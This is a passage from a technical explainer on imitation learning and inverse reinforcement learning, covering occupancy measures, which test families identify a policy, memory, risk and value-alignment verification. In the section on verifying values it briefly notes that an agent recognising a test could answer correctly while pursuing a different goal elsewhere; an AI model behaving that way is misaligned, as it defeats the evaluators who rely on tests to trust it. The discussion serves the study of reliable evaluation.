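| Number of switches | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaping, with Φ = 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Shaping, with Φ = 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The determinant of this 4 × 4 matrix is 1/2, which is nonzero, so the four rows span the space and the two tests separate all occupancy measures.

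We can also solve for the policy directly. If T is the time in state 1 and N is the number of switches, then

b = (N + 2 − T)/2 and d = (N − 2 + T)/2.

The switching probabilities are b/T in state 1 and d/(2−T) in state 2, if the policy visits that state. For "one-way", T = 4/3 and N = 2/3, so b = 2/3 and d = 0. This gives the correct switching probabilities of 0.5 and 0.

Two tests may not identify the behaviour even if they look different. Suppose we replace the number of switches with net departures from state 1 (switches out minus switches back). The new row is (0, 1, 0, −1). Adding the row for time in state 1 gives (1, 2, 0, −1), which is twice the first shaping term. Net departures therefore equal 2 − T for every policy, so the new test adds no information beyond T.

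Whether a test family is rich enough also depends on how the environment works. Suppose that switching back from state 2 now succeeds only half of the time, while the test still counts every attempt. The balance equation for state 1 becomes b − d/2 = 2 − T. Net departures are b − d, so the two scores now determine d and then b, which they could not do in the original environment.

### Identifying one expert

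A family can identify a particular expert without separating all policies. The expert's occupancy measure may lie on the boundary of the polytope, where moving in many directions leads outside it, to points that correspond to no policy.

One test reward is enough to identify a deterministic expert's behaviour. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* shows that for each corner of the polytope, some reward is maximised only there. If the expert's occupancy measure is that corner, any policy that matches the expert's score on this reward also reaches the maximum, and so has the same occupancy measure.

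"Time in state 1" identifies "switch once" in this way. "Switch once" scores 1, and every other occupancy measure gives a higher score, because a policy can spend so little time in state 1 only by leaving at once and never returning. The same test failed to separate "one-way" from "always switch". "Number of switches" identifies "always switch" by itself, because no other policy makes 2 discounted switches.

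Finding such a reward is the IRL problem with the added requirement that no other occupancy measure ties with the expert's. The earlier reward, which subtracts 1 for each step in state 1 and 1 for each switch, fails this because "switch once" ties with "always stay" and "one-way".

We can describe all the rewards that make an expert optimal. Let V(s) be the highest return available from state s under a reward r. No action can do better than V(s), so

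r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − c(s,a), with c(s,a) ≥ 0.

If the expert is optimal, the penalty c is zero on every state-action pair the expert uses. The first two terms on the right form a shaping term, so a policy matches the expert on r exactly when it avoids the pairs with a positive penalty. If the expert is deterministic and c is positive on every pair it doesn't use, matching it on r identifies it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour characterise the set of rewards that make an expert optimal in a more general setting with safety constraints and convex regularisation.

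The simplest penalty is 1 for every departure from the expert's action. It always identifies a deterministic expert, but the designer has to know what the expert does in every state it visits, and could then copy the policy without any test. A reward defined independently of the expert's actions, such as one for reaching a destination quickly, avoids the need for this knowledge only if the designer has good reason to think that it is the right reward and that only one behaviour maximises it.

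Identifying an expert that takes every action in every reachable state with positive probability requires the full |S|(|A|−1) tests. All the entries of its occupancy measure are positive, so the argument for the converse applies at the expert itself. If the tests and shaping terms leave out a direction δ, a small step along δ gives a different policy with the same scores as the expert.

### An expert who is partly random

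We can derive the number of tests for the experts in between from the face of the polytope on which they lie. A face is a flat piece of the polytope, such as a corner, an edge or a side. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, describe the smallest face that contains a given occupancy measure. In a finite MDP, it consists of all occupancy measures that use only the state-action pairs the given one uses. They study undiscounted runs that end in an absorbing set, but this covers the discounted case if a run ends with probability 1−γ after each step.

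Let k be the number of actions the expert uses in a state, minus one, summed over the states it visits. This sum measures how much the expert randomises, and Karwowski and colleagues use it to show that their peeling procedure ends. It is also the dimension of the expert's face, because deleting every action the expert doesn't use and every state it doesn't visit leaves a smaller MDP in which the expert uses every state-action pair. The number of dimensions is again the number of pairs minus the number of states, which is k.

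The full dimension is D = |S|(|A|−1). We assume the expert leaves at least one pair unused, so k < D.

1. The tests have to separate the expert from its neighbours on the face. The face has k dimensions, so this takes at least k tests.
2. Exactly k tests can't be enough. Take another policy that uses some pair the expert doesn't, and move the expert's occupancy measure slightly towards it. The scores may change. Since the k tests separate all k directions of the face, some small movement within the face reverses the change exactly. The result has the expert's scores and uses a new pair.
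3. One more test is enough. Let it count how often the policy uses any pair that the expert doesn't use. The expert scores zero, so a matching policy has to stay on the face, where the other k tests identify it.

The minimum is therefore k + 1 tests if the expert leaves some pair unused, and D tests if it uses them all. A deterministic expert has k = 0 and needs one test. "One-way" uses two actions in state 1 and one in state 2, so k = 1 and it needs two tests, the same number needed to separate all policies.

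In a bigger MDP, identifying one expert can take far fewer tests than identifying every policy. Suppose an expert on the 100-cell grid always takes the same move in a given cell, except in ten of the cells it visits, where it tosses a coin between two moves. Ten tests, one for each of these cells, count how often the expert makes one of the two moves there, and an eleventh counts every move the expert never makes. These 11 tests identify the expert, while identifying every policy takes 300. But to write the eleventh test, the designer has to know which moves the expert never makes, and the designer can't learn that from a short recording.

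Counting the deterministic policies in a mixture instead would be wrong. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that a policy on a face of dimension p is a mixture of at most p + 1 deterministic policies. They also state the converse, that any mixture of p + 1 deterministic policies lies on a face of dimension at most p, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose a run starts in one of two states with equal probability and ends after one choice between two actions. The occupancy measures then form a square. The policy that tosses a coin in both states is an even mixture of two deterministic policies at opposite corners, so the converse would put it on a face of dimension at most one. But it is at the centre of the square, so its smallest face is the whole square, which has dimension two.

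The same paper also shows how a small family fails. For any policy and any d tests, some mixture of at most d + 1 deterministic policies has the same scores. With "time in state 1" as the only test, "coin toss everywhere" scores 3/2. An even mixture of "always stay" and "switch once" also scores 3/2, although it makes half a switch on average instead of one. Similarly, in the earlier example from *Goal completion*, the rocket that docks fast or not at all matched the features despite behaving differently.

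### Infinite spaces and dense span

With infinitely many states or actions, a finite list of tests generally can't separate all policies. Occupancy measures can be rescaled to probability distributions, so results about distributions apply to them. A family of tests is measure-determining if any two distributions that give every test the same average are equal. For distributions of a single real number, such as the distance to the next car, the threshold tests of the Kolmogorov metric are measure-determining.

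Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) give a condition that covers many families used in practice. Their paper, *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, studies generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce data that a discriminator can't distinguish from real examples. They prove that a family of bounded continuous tests separates any two different distributions if its span is dense in the bounded continuous functions. The span consists of all weighted sums of finitely many tests, plus a constant. It is dense if, for every bounded continuous function g and every ε > 0, some function in the span is within ε of g everywhere.

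The proof uses the fact that two distributions that agree on every test also agree on every weighted sum of tests. If one of these sums is within ε of a bounded continuous function g, the two averages of g differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the averages are equal. This holds for every bounded continuous g, and distributions that agree on all of these functions are the same.

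On a compact space, such as a closed and bounded region of the plane, Zhang and colleagues prove that dense span is also necessary for separating every pair of distributions. In a fixed MDP, a smaller family can be enough, because policies can't produce every distribution. As in the finite case, we can add the shaping terms Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] to the tests before checking whether the span is dense, as long as these terms are bounded and continuous. The proof still works because each of them gives every policy the same score.

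The requirement is on the span, so the family itself can be quite small. A single artificial neuron computes σ(w·x + b), where x lists the state and action, w and b are adjustable weights, and σ is a fixed function. Zhang and colleagues apply a classical theorem that, for continuous σ, the family of all such neurons has a dense span on a compact set exactly when σ isn't a polynomial. The common choice σ(z) = max(z, 0) works even with a fixed bound on the weights, because scaling the weights only scales the test.

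The exception for polynomials explains the failure at the end of the control example. If σ(z) = z², every neuron is a quadratic function, so a weighted sum of neurons is also quadratic and cannot closely approximate the fourth-power test that separated the two policies.

Zhang and colleagues add that a family can separate all distributions and still be weak, meaning that two very different distributions can score almost the same on every test. This weakness matters only when scores match approximately rather than exactly.

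### Characteristic kernels

Kernels provide another way to build an infinite family. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two state-action pairs x and y are. Weighted sums of the functions k(·, y), and their limits, form a space of functions with its own measure of size. The test family consists of the functions in this space of size at most 1.

A kernel also turns each distribution P into a function whose value at y is the average of k(x, y) over x drawn from P. *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures* (2010) calls a bounded kernel "characteristic" if it turns different distributions into different functions. The kernel's test family then separates any two different distributions. *A Primer on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2014) lists two well-known characteristic kernels, the Gaussian kernel exp(−σ‖x−y‖²) and the inverse multiquadric (c + ‖x−y‖²)^(−β)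 with β greater than half the number of dimensions.

It isn't necessary to search through the tests one by one, because the largest gap over the whole family has a formula:

d(P, Q)² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q.

For example, suppose one controller always pushes with force +1 or −1, each with probability 1/2. Another does nothing with probability 3/4 and otherwise pushes with force +2 or −2, each with probability 1/8. Both have a mean push of 0 and a mean squared push of 1. The kernel (1 + xy)² produces only quadratic tests, so it gives a distance of zero. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x−y)²) gives

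d² ≈ 0.509 + 0.601 − 0.644 = 0.466,

and so a distance of about 0.68.

### Which rewards a family already covers

Even when the tests don't identify the expert's behaviour, they can cover rewards outside the original family. Müller's maximal generator contains all the rewards they cover. It is the largest set of tests that gives the same distances as the original family. A reward g belongs to it if, for every pair of distributions, the gap on g is no larger than the largest gap in the family. A policy that passes the original tests with tolerance ε therefore passes every test in the maximal generator with the same tolerance.

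*Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (2023) notes that each family has only one maximal generator, which lets us compare families. If the maximal generator of one family contains all the tests of another, the distance under the first is always at least as large as the distance under the second.

In a finite MDP where every state is reachable, we can add shaping terms to Müller's combinations. For a finite family, the covered rewards are those of the form

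g = a₁f₁ + … + aₖfₖ + a shaping term, with |a₁| + … + |aₖ| ≤ 1.

In the two-state example, the number of switches out of state 1 is (N + 2 − T)/2. The weights on N and T are 1/2 and −1/2, so their sizes add up to 1 and the family covers this reward. Time spent on "stay" in state 1 is (3T − N − 2)/2. The sizes of these weights add up to 2, so the gap on this reward can be twice the largest gap on the original tests. With an exact match both gaps are zero, so the size of the weights doesn't matter. Exact matching therefore covers the whole span of the tests and shaping terms, and the rank condition requires this span to include every reward.

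On infinite spaces, a small family of tests can cover a much larger set of rewards. *Directional differentiability for supremum-type functionals* (2019) points out that the threshold tests and the set of all functions with total variation 1 produce the same distance, the Kolmogorov metric. The total variation of a function is the sum of all its rises and falls. Suppose a comfort reward for drivers rises by 1/2 as the distance to the next car approaches its ideal value and falls by 1/2 beyond it. Its total variation is 1, so threshold tests on the distance cover it. A reward that jumps between 0 and 1 at every metre for 50 metres has a total variation of about 50, so the gap on that reward could be up to about 50 times the largest gap on the threshold tests.

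*First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019) also gives the maximal generator for the total variation metric, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. This generator contains every function whose highest and lowest values differ by at most 1. The jumping reward is one of these functions, so tests based on all events cover it at the same tolerance. An exact match on either family identifies the distribution, but the two families cover different rewards at a given tolerance.

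### Tests that depend only on the state

Many natural tests, such as whether a car is in the middle lane, ignore the action. Even all such tests together determine only the total time the policy spends in each state. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these totals the state occupancy, which is the occupancy measure summed over actions.

The rank condition shows that this never separates all policies if every state is reachable and there are at least two actions everywhere. The state-only tests have |S| dimensions. One of these is the constant reward, which is also a shaping term, so at most |S| − 1 of them help. Separating all policies takes |S|(|A|−1) tests. State-only tests therefore fall short by at least

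|S|(|A|−1) − (|S|−1) = |S|(|A|−2) + 1.

With two actions, they may be only one test short. With four moves on the 100-cell grid, they are at least 201 short.

State-only tests miss two kinds of difference in behaviour. First, two actions may lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. A driver who signals before changing lanes and one who doesn't may pass through the same positions at the same speeds, so tests of position and speed score them equally. Second, two actions may lead to different states while the totals still agree, as they do for "one-way" and "always switch".

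Tests that depend only on the state can still identify some experts. "Time in state 1" identified both "switch once" and "always stay", because these policies have the lowest and the highest possible scores.

If the recordings contain no actions, the designer may be able to infer them from consecutive states. In the two-state example, a change of state shows that the agent switched. If actions can be recorded, the designer can instead include the previous state and action in the description of the current state. The discounted time spent with (s, a) as the previous pair is then γμ(s, a), so state-only tests on the longer description recover the original occupancy measure.

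### A checklist for designers

1. Decide whether the tests need to identify the behaviour. If the aim is to do well on a known set of rewards, check only that the tests cover them. To do this, solve for weights that write each reward as a combination of tests and shaping terms.
2. Remove unreachable states and count the remaining states and actions. Fewer than |S|(|A|−1) tests can't separate all policies.
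3. Write each test as a row with one entry for each state-action pair, and add one shaping row per state. If the rank of this matrix equals the number of pairs, the family separates all occupancy measures.
4. If the rank is too low, find a nonzero δ that is orthogonal to every row. Add a small multiple of it to the occupancy measure of a fully random policy, subtract the same multiple, and compare the two resulting policies. With only "time in state 1" in the two-state example, δ = (−1, 1, −1, 1). Starting from "coin toss everywhere" and using a multiple of 0.1 gives one policy that switches with probabilities 0.57 and 0.7 and another that switches with probabilities 0.43 and 0.3. If such a difference matters, add δ itself as a test, which raises the rank by one.
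5. If only one expert matters, use linear programming to find the lowest and highest possible value of each entry of the occupancy measure, given the balance equations and the expert's scores. The tests identify the expert exactly when the two values agree for every entry. For "one-way" with only "time in state 1", the number of switches back can be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the test isn't enough.
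6. If the transition rule is unknown, count every action except a default one in each state, because this works for any transition rule. If the transition rule is known but later changes, repeat the rank check.
7. For continuous states or actions, avoid relying only on polynomials of limited degree or on tests that ignore the action. Neurons with a non-polynomial σ and characteristic kernels, applied to states and actions together, can separate all occupancy measures.

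## What can even a complete family of Markov rewards not detect?

A complete family of Markov rewards determines a policy's occupancy measure, but two policies with the same occupancy measure can still differ in how they would act in states that neither visits, in how they use memory, in how much their returns vary from run to run, or in what they do when the environment changes. Adding more Markov rewards or replacing the IPM with another distance won't reveal these differences, because both methods compare only the occupancy measures, which are equal.

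Many imitation methods have the same limitations. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes imitation as matching the expert's occupancy measure and treats the choice of distance as central.

### States the policy never visits

When p = 0 in the two-state example, the policy never reaches state 2, so q has no effect on any score. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that no ranking of score vectors can express a preference between policies that differ only in states they never visit. To express such a preference, the designer has to refer to the policy itself, not just to what happens when it runs.

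Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, consider it unimportant to specify a policy in such states, because the policy will almost surely never visit them. That is reasonable as long as nothing else moves the agent, but q matters if a fault or a gust of wind puts the agent in state 2.

The remedy is to start some runs in the missing states. If one run in ten starts in state 2, a policy with p = 0 has a switch score of 0.2q/(1+q), which rises from 0 at q = 0 to 0.1 at q = 1. If every run starts there, the score is 2q/(1+q), which rises from 0 to 1. The designer must be able to put the policy in these states and, for matching, must also know what the expert does there.

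Ordinary demonstrations may not provide this knowledge. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a human who starts from the usual place may never reach the state where the learner went wrong. In their version for recorded runs, the human therefore starts the demonstration from that state.

A tester who can't create these situations may still be able to ask the policy what it would do. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, show that in a finite environment, a tester can check that a policy is optimal for a known reward by reading its action probabilities in every state. Sampling actions gives weaker evidence, because a policy that chooses a bad action 10% of the time still gives ten good answers in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and no finite number of samples can rule out such a policy.

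### Memory

Most of the policies so far choose their actions from the current state alone. An exception is the earlier coin policy, a mixture that tosses a fair coin before the run to choose between "always stay" and "always switch". The agent's action in state 1 depends on the toss, which an observer can work out from the agent's earlier actions but not from the state.

In the order (1, stay), (1, switch), (2, stay), (2, switch), its occupancy measure is (1, 2/3, 0, 1/3). Dividing each entry by the total for its state gives a memoryless policy:

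p = (2/3)/(5/3) = 0.4 and q = (1/3)/(1/3) = 1.

The memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure as the coin policy, so the two score the same on every Markov test. But the probability of starting with three "stay" actions is 0.5 under the coin policy and 0.6³ = 0.216 under the memoryless policy.

The same construction works for every policy with memory, because its occupancy measure also satisfies the balance equations. Laroche and colleagues extend this to infinite spaces and to some undiscounted problems. They had seen the basic theorem only in unpublished lecture notes, but *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) traces a proof to Borkar (1988).

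A policy and its memoryless equivalent can differ greatly. An example from Laroche and colleagues has one state and two actions, "continue" and "end". Suppose a policy continues three times and then ends, so every run has four steps. With a discount of 0.5, the total occupancy is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 15/8, and "end" contributes 1/8 of it. The memoryless equivalent therefore ends with probability 1/15 at each step, and its runs last 15 steps on average.

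We can detect this difference by changing the discount, because the memoryless policy that matches the coin policy depends on γ. The matching p is 1/(2+γ), which is 0.4 at γ = 0.5 and about 0.34 at γ = 0.9, so no single memoryless policy matches the coin policy at both discounts.

But tests at several discounts can't detect every use of memory. For example, an agent might toss a new coin at every second step, staying in state 1 for two steps on tails and switching to state 2 and back on heads. At any given step, this agent has the same probability of being in each state and taking each action as the agent that tosses one coin per run, so the two match on every Markov test at every discount.

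The remedy is to use trajectory tests, which assign a number to each complete run. A policy's score is the average of these numbers. The table compares the three policies on two Markov tests and two trajectory tests, all with a discount of 0.5.

| Policy | Time in state 1 | Number of switches | Probability of three initial "stay" actions | Switches directly after a "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin per run | 5/3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
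| Memoryless (p = 0.4, q = 1) | 5/3 | 1 | 0.216 | 0.2 |
| New coin every second step | 5/3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1/12 |

The last test depends on only two steps at a time, so it becomes an ordinary Markov test if the designer includes the previous action in the state. A reward machine, one of the formalisms that Subramani and colleagues compare, generalises this by letting the reward depend on a finite record of the run so far. The designer must choose what to record, and a record of only the last action would miss a habit that depends on something ten steps earlier.

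Other trajectory tests are impossible to complete. Linear temporal logic, for example, is a formal language that can express "the agent never switches", which no recording of finite length can confirm. A test based on this statement gives "always stay" a score of 1 and gives 0 to a policy that leaves state 1 with probability 0.001 at each step, because that policy almost surely leaves eventually. The discounted number of switches, however, rises only from 0 to about 0.002. Subramani and colleagues prove that Markov scores always change continuously with the policy, whereas scores based on temporal logic can jump.

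Trajectory tests are unnecessary if the designer knows that neither the learner nor the expert uses memory. Subramani and colleagues prove that two memoryless policies have the same occupancy measure exactly when they produce the same distribution over runs. A memoryless policy's occupancy measure determines its action probabilities in every state it visits, and these determine how likely each run is.

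It is harder to be sure that a human expert doesn't use memory. The learner may use it too. Abbeel and Ng's loop, for example, ended with a mixture of "always stay" and "switch once". Dividing that mixture's occupancy measure by the state totals converts it into "one-way", the expert's policy. The conversion recovers the expert's policy here because the expert was memoryless. If the expert had tossed one coin per run, the conversion would have removed the feature the designer wanted to copy.

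### Risk and spread

An expected return doesn't measure how much the return varies from run to run. With one coin flip per run, the discounted number of switches is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its mean is 1 and its variance is 1.

The memoryless policy has the same mean but a smaller variance. Let N be its discounted number of switches from state 1. With probability 0.6 the agent stays, and N is half of a new independent copy N′. With probability 0.4 it switches out and back, and N = 1.5 + N′/4. Squaring both cases and averaging gives

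E[N²] = 0.175 E[N²] + 1.2,

so E[N²] = 16/11 and the variance is 5/11 ≈ 0.45.

Among memoryless policies, a difference in the spread of returns can go undetected only if the family is incomplete. For example, "always switch" and "one-way" both average 4/3 units of time in state 1, but the return is 4/3 in every run of "always switch" and ranges from 1 to 2 under "one-way". A complete family distinguishes these two policies and so also detects the difference in spread.

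Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, argue that standard imitation learning ignores the expert's attitude to risk, which can be the most important part of a demonstration in finance or driving. They discuss earlier methods that also match the expert's conditional value at risk (CVaR) at a single level α, which is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. If switches are rewarded and α = 0.5, the CVaR is 0 for the one-coin-per-run policy and about 0.41 for the memoryless policy, so this test distinguishes the two. Lazzati and Metelli object that a single level captures only a narrow part of the return distribution.

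They instead match the whole distribution of returns, measuring the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which for returns is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. This distance is also an IPM, whose tests are all functions of the return with slope at most 1. If the distance is at most ε, the means differ by at most ε and the CVaRs at level α differ by at most ε/α.

A learner may need memory to pass these tests. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 point with equal probability, then reaches the same state either way, where it can take one more point or decline it. The expert takes the second point only if it received the first, so its total is 0 or 2. A memoryless agent can't tell the two cases apart, so it takes the second point with some fixed probability c. Its total is 0 with probability (1−c)/2, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability c/2. The Wasserstein distance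 between this distribution and the expert's is c/2 + (1−c)/2 = 1/2, whatever c is. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a gap of at least 0.5 can occur with a horizon of only three steps.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that the learner can reproduce the expert's return distribution exactly by remembering only the reward it has collected so far, rather than the whole run. In each state and at each step, it copies the expert's average action probabilities given that running total. To keep the memory small, they round rewards to multiples of θ, which adds an error of at most Hθ over H steps.

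This method requires the expert's reward, which the designer often doesn't know. When the reward is unknown, Lazzati and Metelli ask the learner to match the return distribution for every possible reward. Their algorithm for this harder problem assumes the transition rule is known and relies on an idealised subroutine called an oracle.

Risk tests can be as informative as tests on whole runs. Subramani and colleagues prove that any function of a run can be written as a function of the return on a suitable Markov reward. The proof uses a reward that gives every run a different return, so the return identifies the run. The resulting functions may be extremely irregular, and a designer would rarely find them useful.

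### Other environments

A test in one environment may not show what an agent will do in another. Suppose two agents always stay in state 1, one because it wants to be there and the other because it dislikes pressing "switch". If someone swaps the effects of "stay" and "switch", the first agent learns to press "switch", which now keeps it in state 1. The second keeps pressing "stay" and moves back and forth. No Markov test in the original environment could have distinguished the agents, because their occupancy measures there were identical.

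The remedy is to observe behaviour in several environments. Amin and colleagues study a human whose reward θ(s) stays the same across tasks, while each task adds a known reward R(s). For example, θ might reward courtesy to pedestrians, and R might reward parking successfully. Behaviour in one task can't identify θ, but if two versions of θ lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task, they differ only by a constant.

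If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. It builds an environment in which every state has two actions: stay there forever, or move permanently to a reference state with zero reward. The human stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. By adjusting R(s), the learner halves the range of possible values of θ(s) after each demonstration. If θ(s) is known to lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations locate it to within 0.01. The number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states, because each one shows the human's choice in every state.

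The learner needs many more demonstrations if it can't choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues have it keep an ellipsoid of possible values of θ and act as if the centre were correct. When its policy loses more than ε, the human demonstrates, and the learner discards the half of the ellipsoid that conflicts with the demonstration. With d unknown parameters, the learner makes at most

2d(d+1) log(4√d/ε)

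such mistakes. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065. The authors also prove that at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes are unavoidable in the worst case. Making few mistakes doesn't mean that the learner has identified θ. If the same task returns every day, it can copy the first demonstration forever without learning anything else.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when two environments are enough. They assume that the experts share a reward, follow softmax policies and act in environments with known transition rules. The expert in environment i restricts the reward to

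r(s,a) = λ log πᵢ(a|s) + vᵢ(s) − γᵢEᵢ[vᵢ(s′)],

where λ is the weight on entropy and vᵢ is an unknown value function. Setting the two expressions for r equal gives one linear equation for each state-action pair, with 2|S| unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so one direction always remains free. The reward is therefore identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1.

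In the two-state example, suppose the second environment differs only in that switching back from state 2 works half of the time. Let u₁ and u₂ be changes to the two value functions that leave all the equations satisfied. The equations for "stay" make u₁ and u₂ equal, so call both of them u. The equation for switching back then becomes

u(2) − ½u(1) = u(2) − ¼u(1) − ¼u(2),

which gives u(1) = u(2). Only a constant remains free, so observing softmax experts in both environments identifies the reward up to a constant. Two experts in the original environment with different discounts would also be enough.

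The designer cannot identify some rewards, however many experts they observe. Suppose part of the state is the weather, which no action can affect. A bonus for sunny days then never changes anyone's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable when the state includes such a variable, even if the variable evolves differently in different environments.

Predicting behaviour in a new environment may still be possible. Rolland and colleagues give another rank condition, under which every reward that explains the observed experts also produces an optimal policy in a third environment. They tested it on a grid with a randomly changing wind. Observing more than four experts added no information about the reward, and the reward recovered from four was enough to train an optimal policy for a new wind distribution. In a model of a firm's investments, the rank was 552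 instead of the required 799, so the full reward was not identifiable. Restricting the reward to three known accounting features made it exactly identifiable.

### Verifying values with two environments

A designer who already knows the right reward can check an agent's values without inferring the agent's exact reward. Brown and colleagues compare this to a driving test. An agent passes if, from every state, its policy scores within ε of the optimum under the human's reward. They assume the agent is rational, meaning it chooses only actions that are optimal for some reward of its own.

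Tests for a single environment often use questions about which of two runs the agent prefers, which can include runs the agent would never produce itself. In a simulated driving task with artificial human preferences, the best tests classified agents with 100% accuracy, and one had only six questions. A pilot study with real human preferences reached 72%.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments can verify an agent across infinitely many others with the same states and reward. The reward in this theorem depends only on the state. The test works as follows:

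1. Rescale the human's reward so that the best state is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. Let R(s) be the rescaled value of state s.
2. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there forever and taking a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise.
3. In one environment, set α slightly below R(s), at R(s) − η, where η = ε(1−γ)/2. The agent must decline every gamble.
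4. In the other environment, set α slightly above R(s), at R(s) + η. The agent must accept every gamble.

If either formula gives a probability below 0 or above 1, the tester uses 0 or 1 instead.

Suppose the best state is reaching the destination, the worst is a crash, and waiting in traffic is worth 0.6. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, η is 0.05. The agent must prefer waiting to a gamble with a 55% chance of arriving and a 45% chance of crashing, but it must prefer the gamble if the chance of arriving is 65% and the chance of crashing is 35%. Its own rescaled value for waiting must then lie between 0.55 and 0.65.

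An agent that passes has a rescaled reward within η of the human's in every state. Any policy's scores under the two rewards therefore differ by at most η/(1−γ) = ε/2. The agent may underrate the best policy and overrate its own by up to ε/2 each, so under the human's reward its policy scores at most ε below the best.

The theorem allows the discount to vary between environments, but this proof covers only discounts up to the γ used to calculate η. With η = 0.05, the bound on the loss is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. An acceptable agent can also fail the test. An agent that misjudges a single intermediate state by slightly more than η fails, although its loss can't be much more than ε/2.

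The assumptions are demanding. An agent that makes occasional mistakes isn't rational in the required sense, and an agent that recognises the test could give the right answers but pursue a different goal elsewhere. The tester must be free to build environments with any transition probabilities, including permanent gambles between the best and worst states. This may be easy in a simulator, but a tester can't set up a 45% chance of crashing a real car. There are only two queries, but each requires the agent's entire policy, so a million states would mean about two million choices.

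### The cost of richer tests

Richer tests require more data and more access, so a designer could reasonably choose a limited family of tests when a complete one is impractical. In the two-state example, there are 2ᵀ possible sequences of T actions, so determining their probabilities takes 2ᵀ − 1 trajectory tests, which is 7 for three steps and more than a million for twenty.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that matching a return distribution in total variation can require exponentially many demonstrations, even when the learner knows the environment and the reward. They chose the Wasserstein distance partly to avoid this. Subramani and colleagues also found that none of the 17 formalisms is both among the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

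A designer can often avoid most of this work by testing for a particular failure. One test of switches directly after a "stay" was enough to expose the coin policy, and a few runs from an unusual starting state can check a recovery procedure. These tests work only for failures the designer has thought of.

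## How much do approximate scores and limited data guarantee?

In practice a learner never matches the expert's scores exactly, and the designer can only estimate those scores from a limited number of demonstrations. Scores close to the expert's still limit how badly the learner can do on the true reward, if the test rewards nearly cover it.

### From score gaps to a bound on the loss

Suppose a policy π scores within ε of the expert on each of k tests. Suppose also that the true reward has the form

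r = w₁f₁ + … + wₖfₖ + a shaping term + e,

where the leftover e lies between −η and η for every state and action. Scores are linear in the reward, and the shaping term shifts both policies' scores equally, so the learner's loss is

J_r(π_E) − J_r(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ[J_fᵢ(π_E) − J_fᵢ(π)] + [J_e(π_E) − J_e(π)].

Each bracket in the sum is at most ε in size, so the whole sum is at most ‖w‖₁ε, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |wₖ|. A reward of at most η per step adds up to at most η/(1−γ) over a run. In the worst case the expert gains that much from e and the learner loses that much. Therefore

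loss ≤ ‖w‖₁ε + 2η/(1−γ).

If γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, ‖w‖₁ = 3 and η = 0.02, the first term is 0.3 and the second is 0.04/0.1 = 0.4, so the loss is at most 0.7. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 10, so the learner loses at most 7% of the range. Better matching can reduce only the first term, so to reduce the second, the designer needs tests that describe the true reward more closely. With γ = 0.99, the second term would be 4, because the part of the true reward that the tests miss would accumulate for about ten times as long.

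The bound holds for every way of writing r in this form, so the designer can use the one that gives the smallest bound. In the two-state example, where γ = 0.5, let the true reward be 1 for each "stay" in state 1. As shown earlier, testing both time in state 1 and the number of switches limits the loss on this reward to 2ε. With time in state 1 as the only test, the smallest possible leftover is η = 1/4, and the bound becomes 1.5ε + 1. Even with an exact match on this test, the bound is still 1. The actual worst case is a loss of 2/3, when the expert is "one-way" and the learner is "always switch".

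The same bound applies to the one-sided criterion if no weight is negative. A policy that falls short of the expert by at most ε on each test then loses at most ‖w‖₁ε + 2η/(1−γ), however far it exceeds the expert on other tests.

### How many demonstrations the tests need

To estimate the expert's score on a test, the designer averages its return over n independent runs. If the test lies between 0 and 1, the return of one run lies between 0 and B = 1/(1−γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, the estimate misses the true score by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²/B²). With k tests, the probability that at least one estimate misses by more than t is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

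t = B √(log(2k/δ)/(2n)).

The number of tests appears only inside a logarithm in the error bound, because the same runs provide an estimate for every test. With γ = 0.9, 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the worst error is at most 0.55 for 10 tests and 0.73 for 1,000 tests. To reduce it to 0.1, the designer needs about 30,000 runs for 10 tests and 53,000 for 1,000, so a hundred times as many tests require less than twice as much data.

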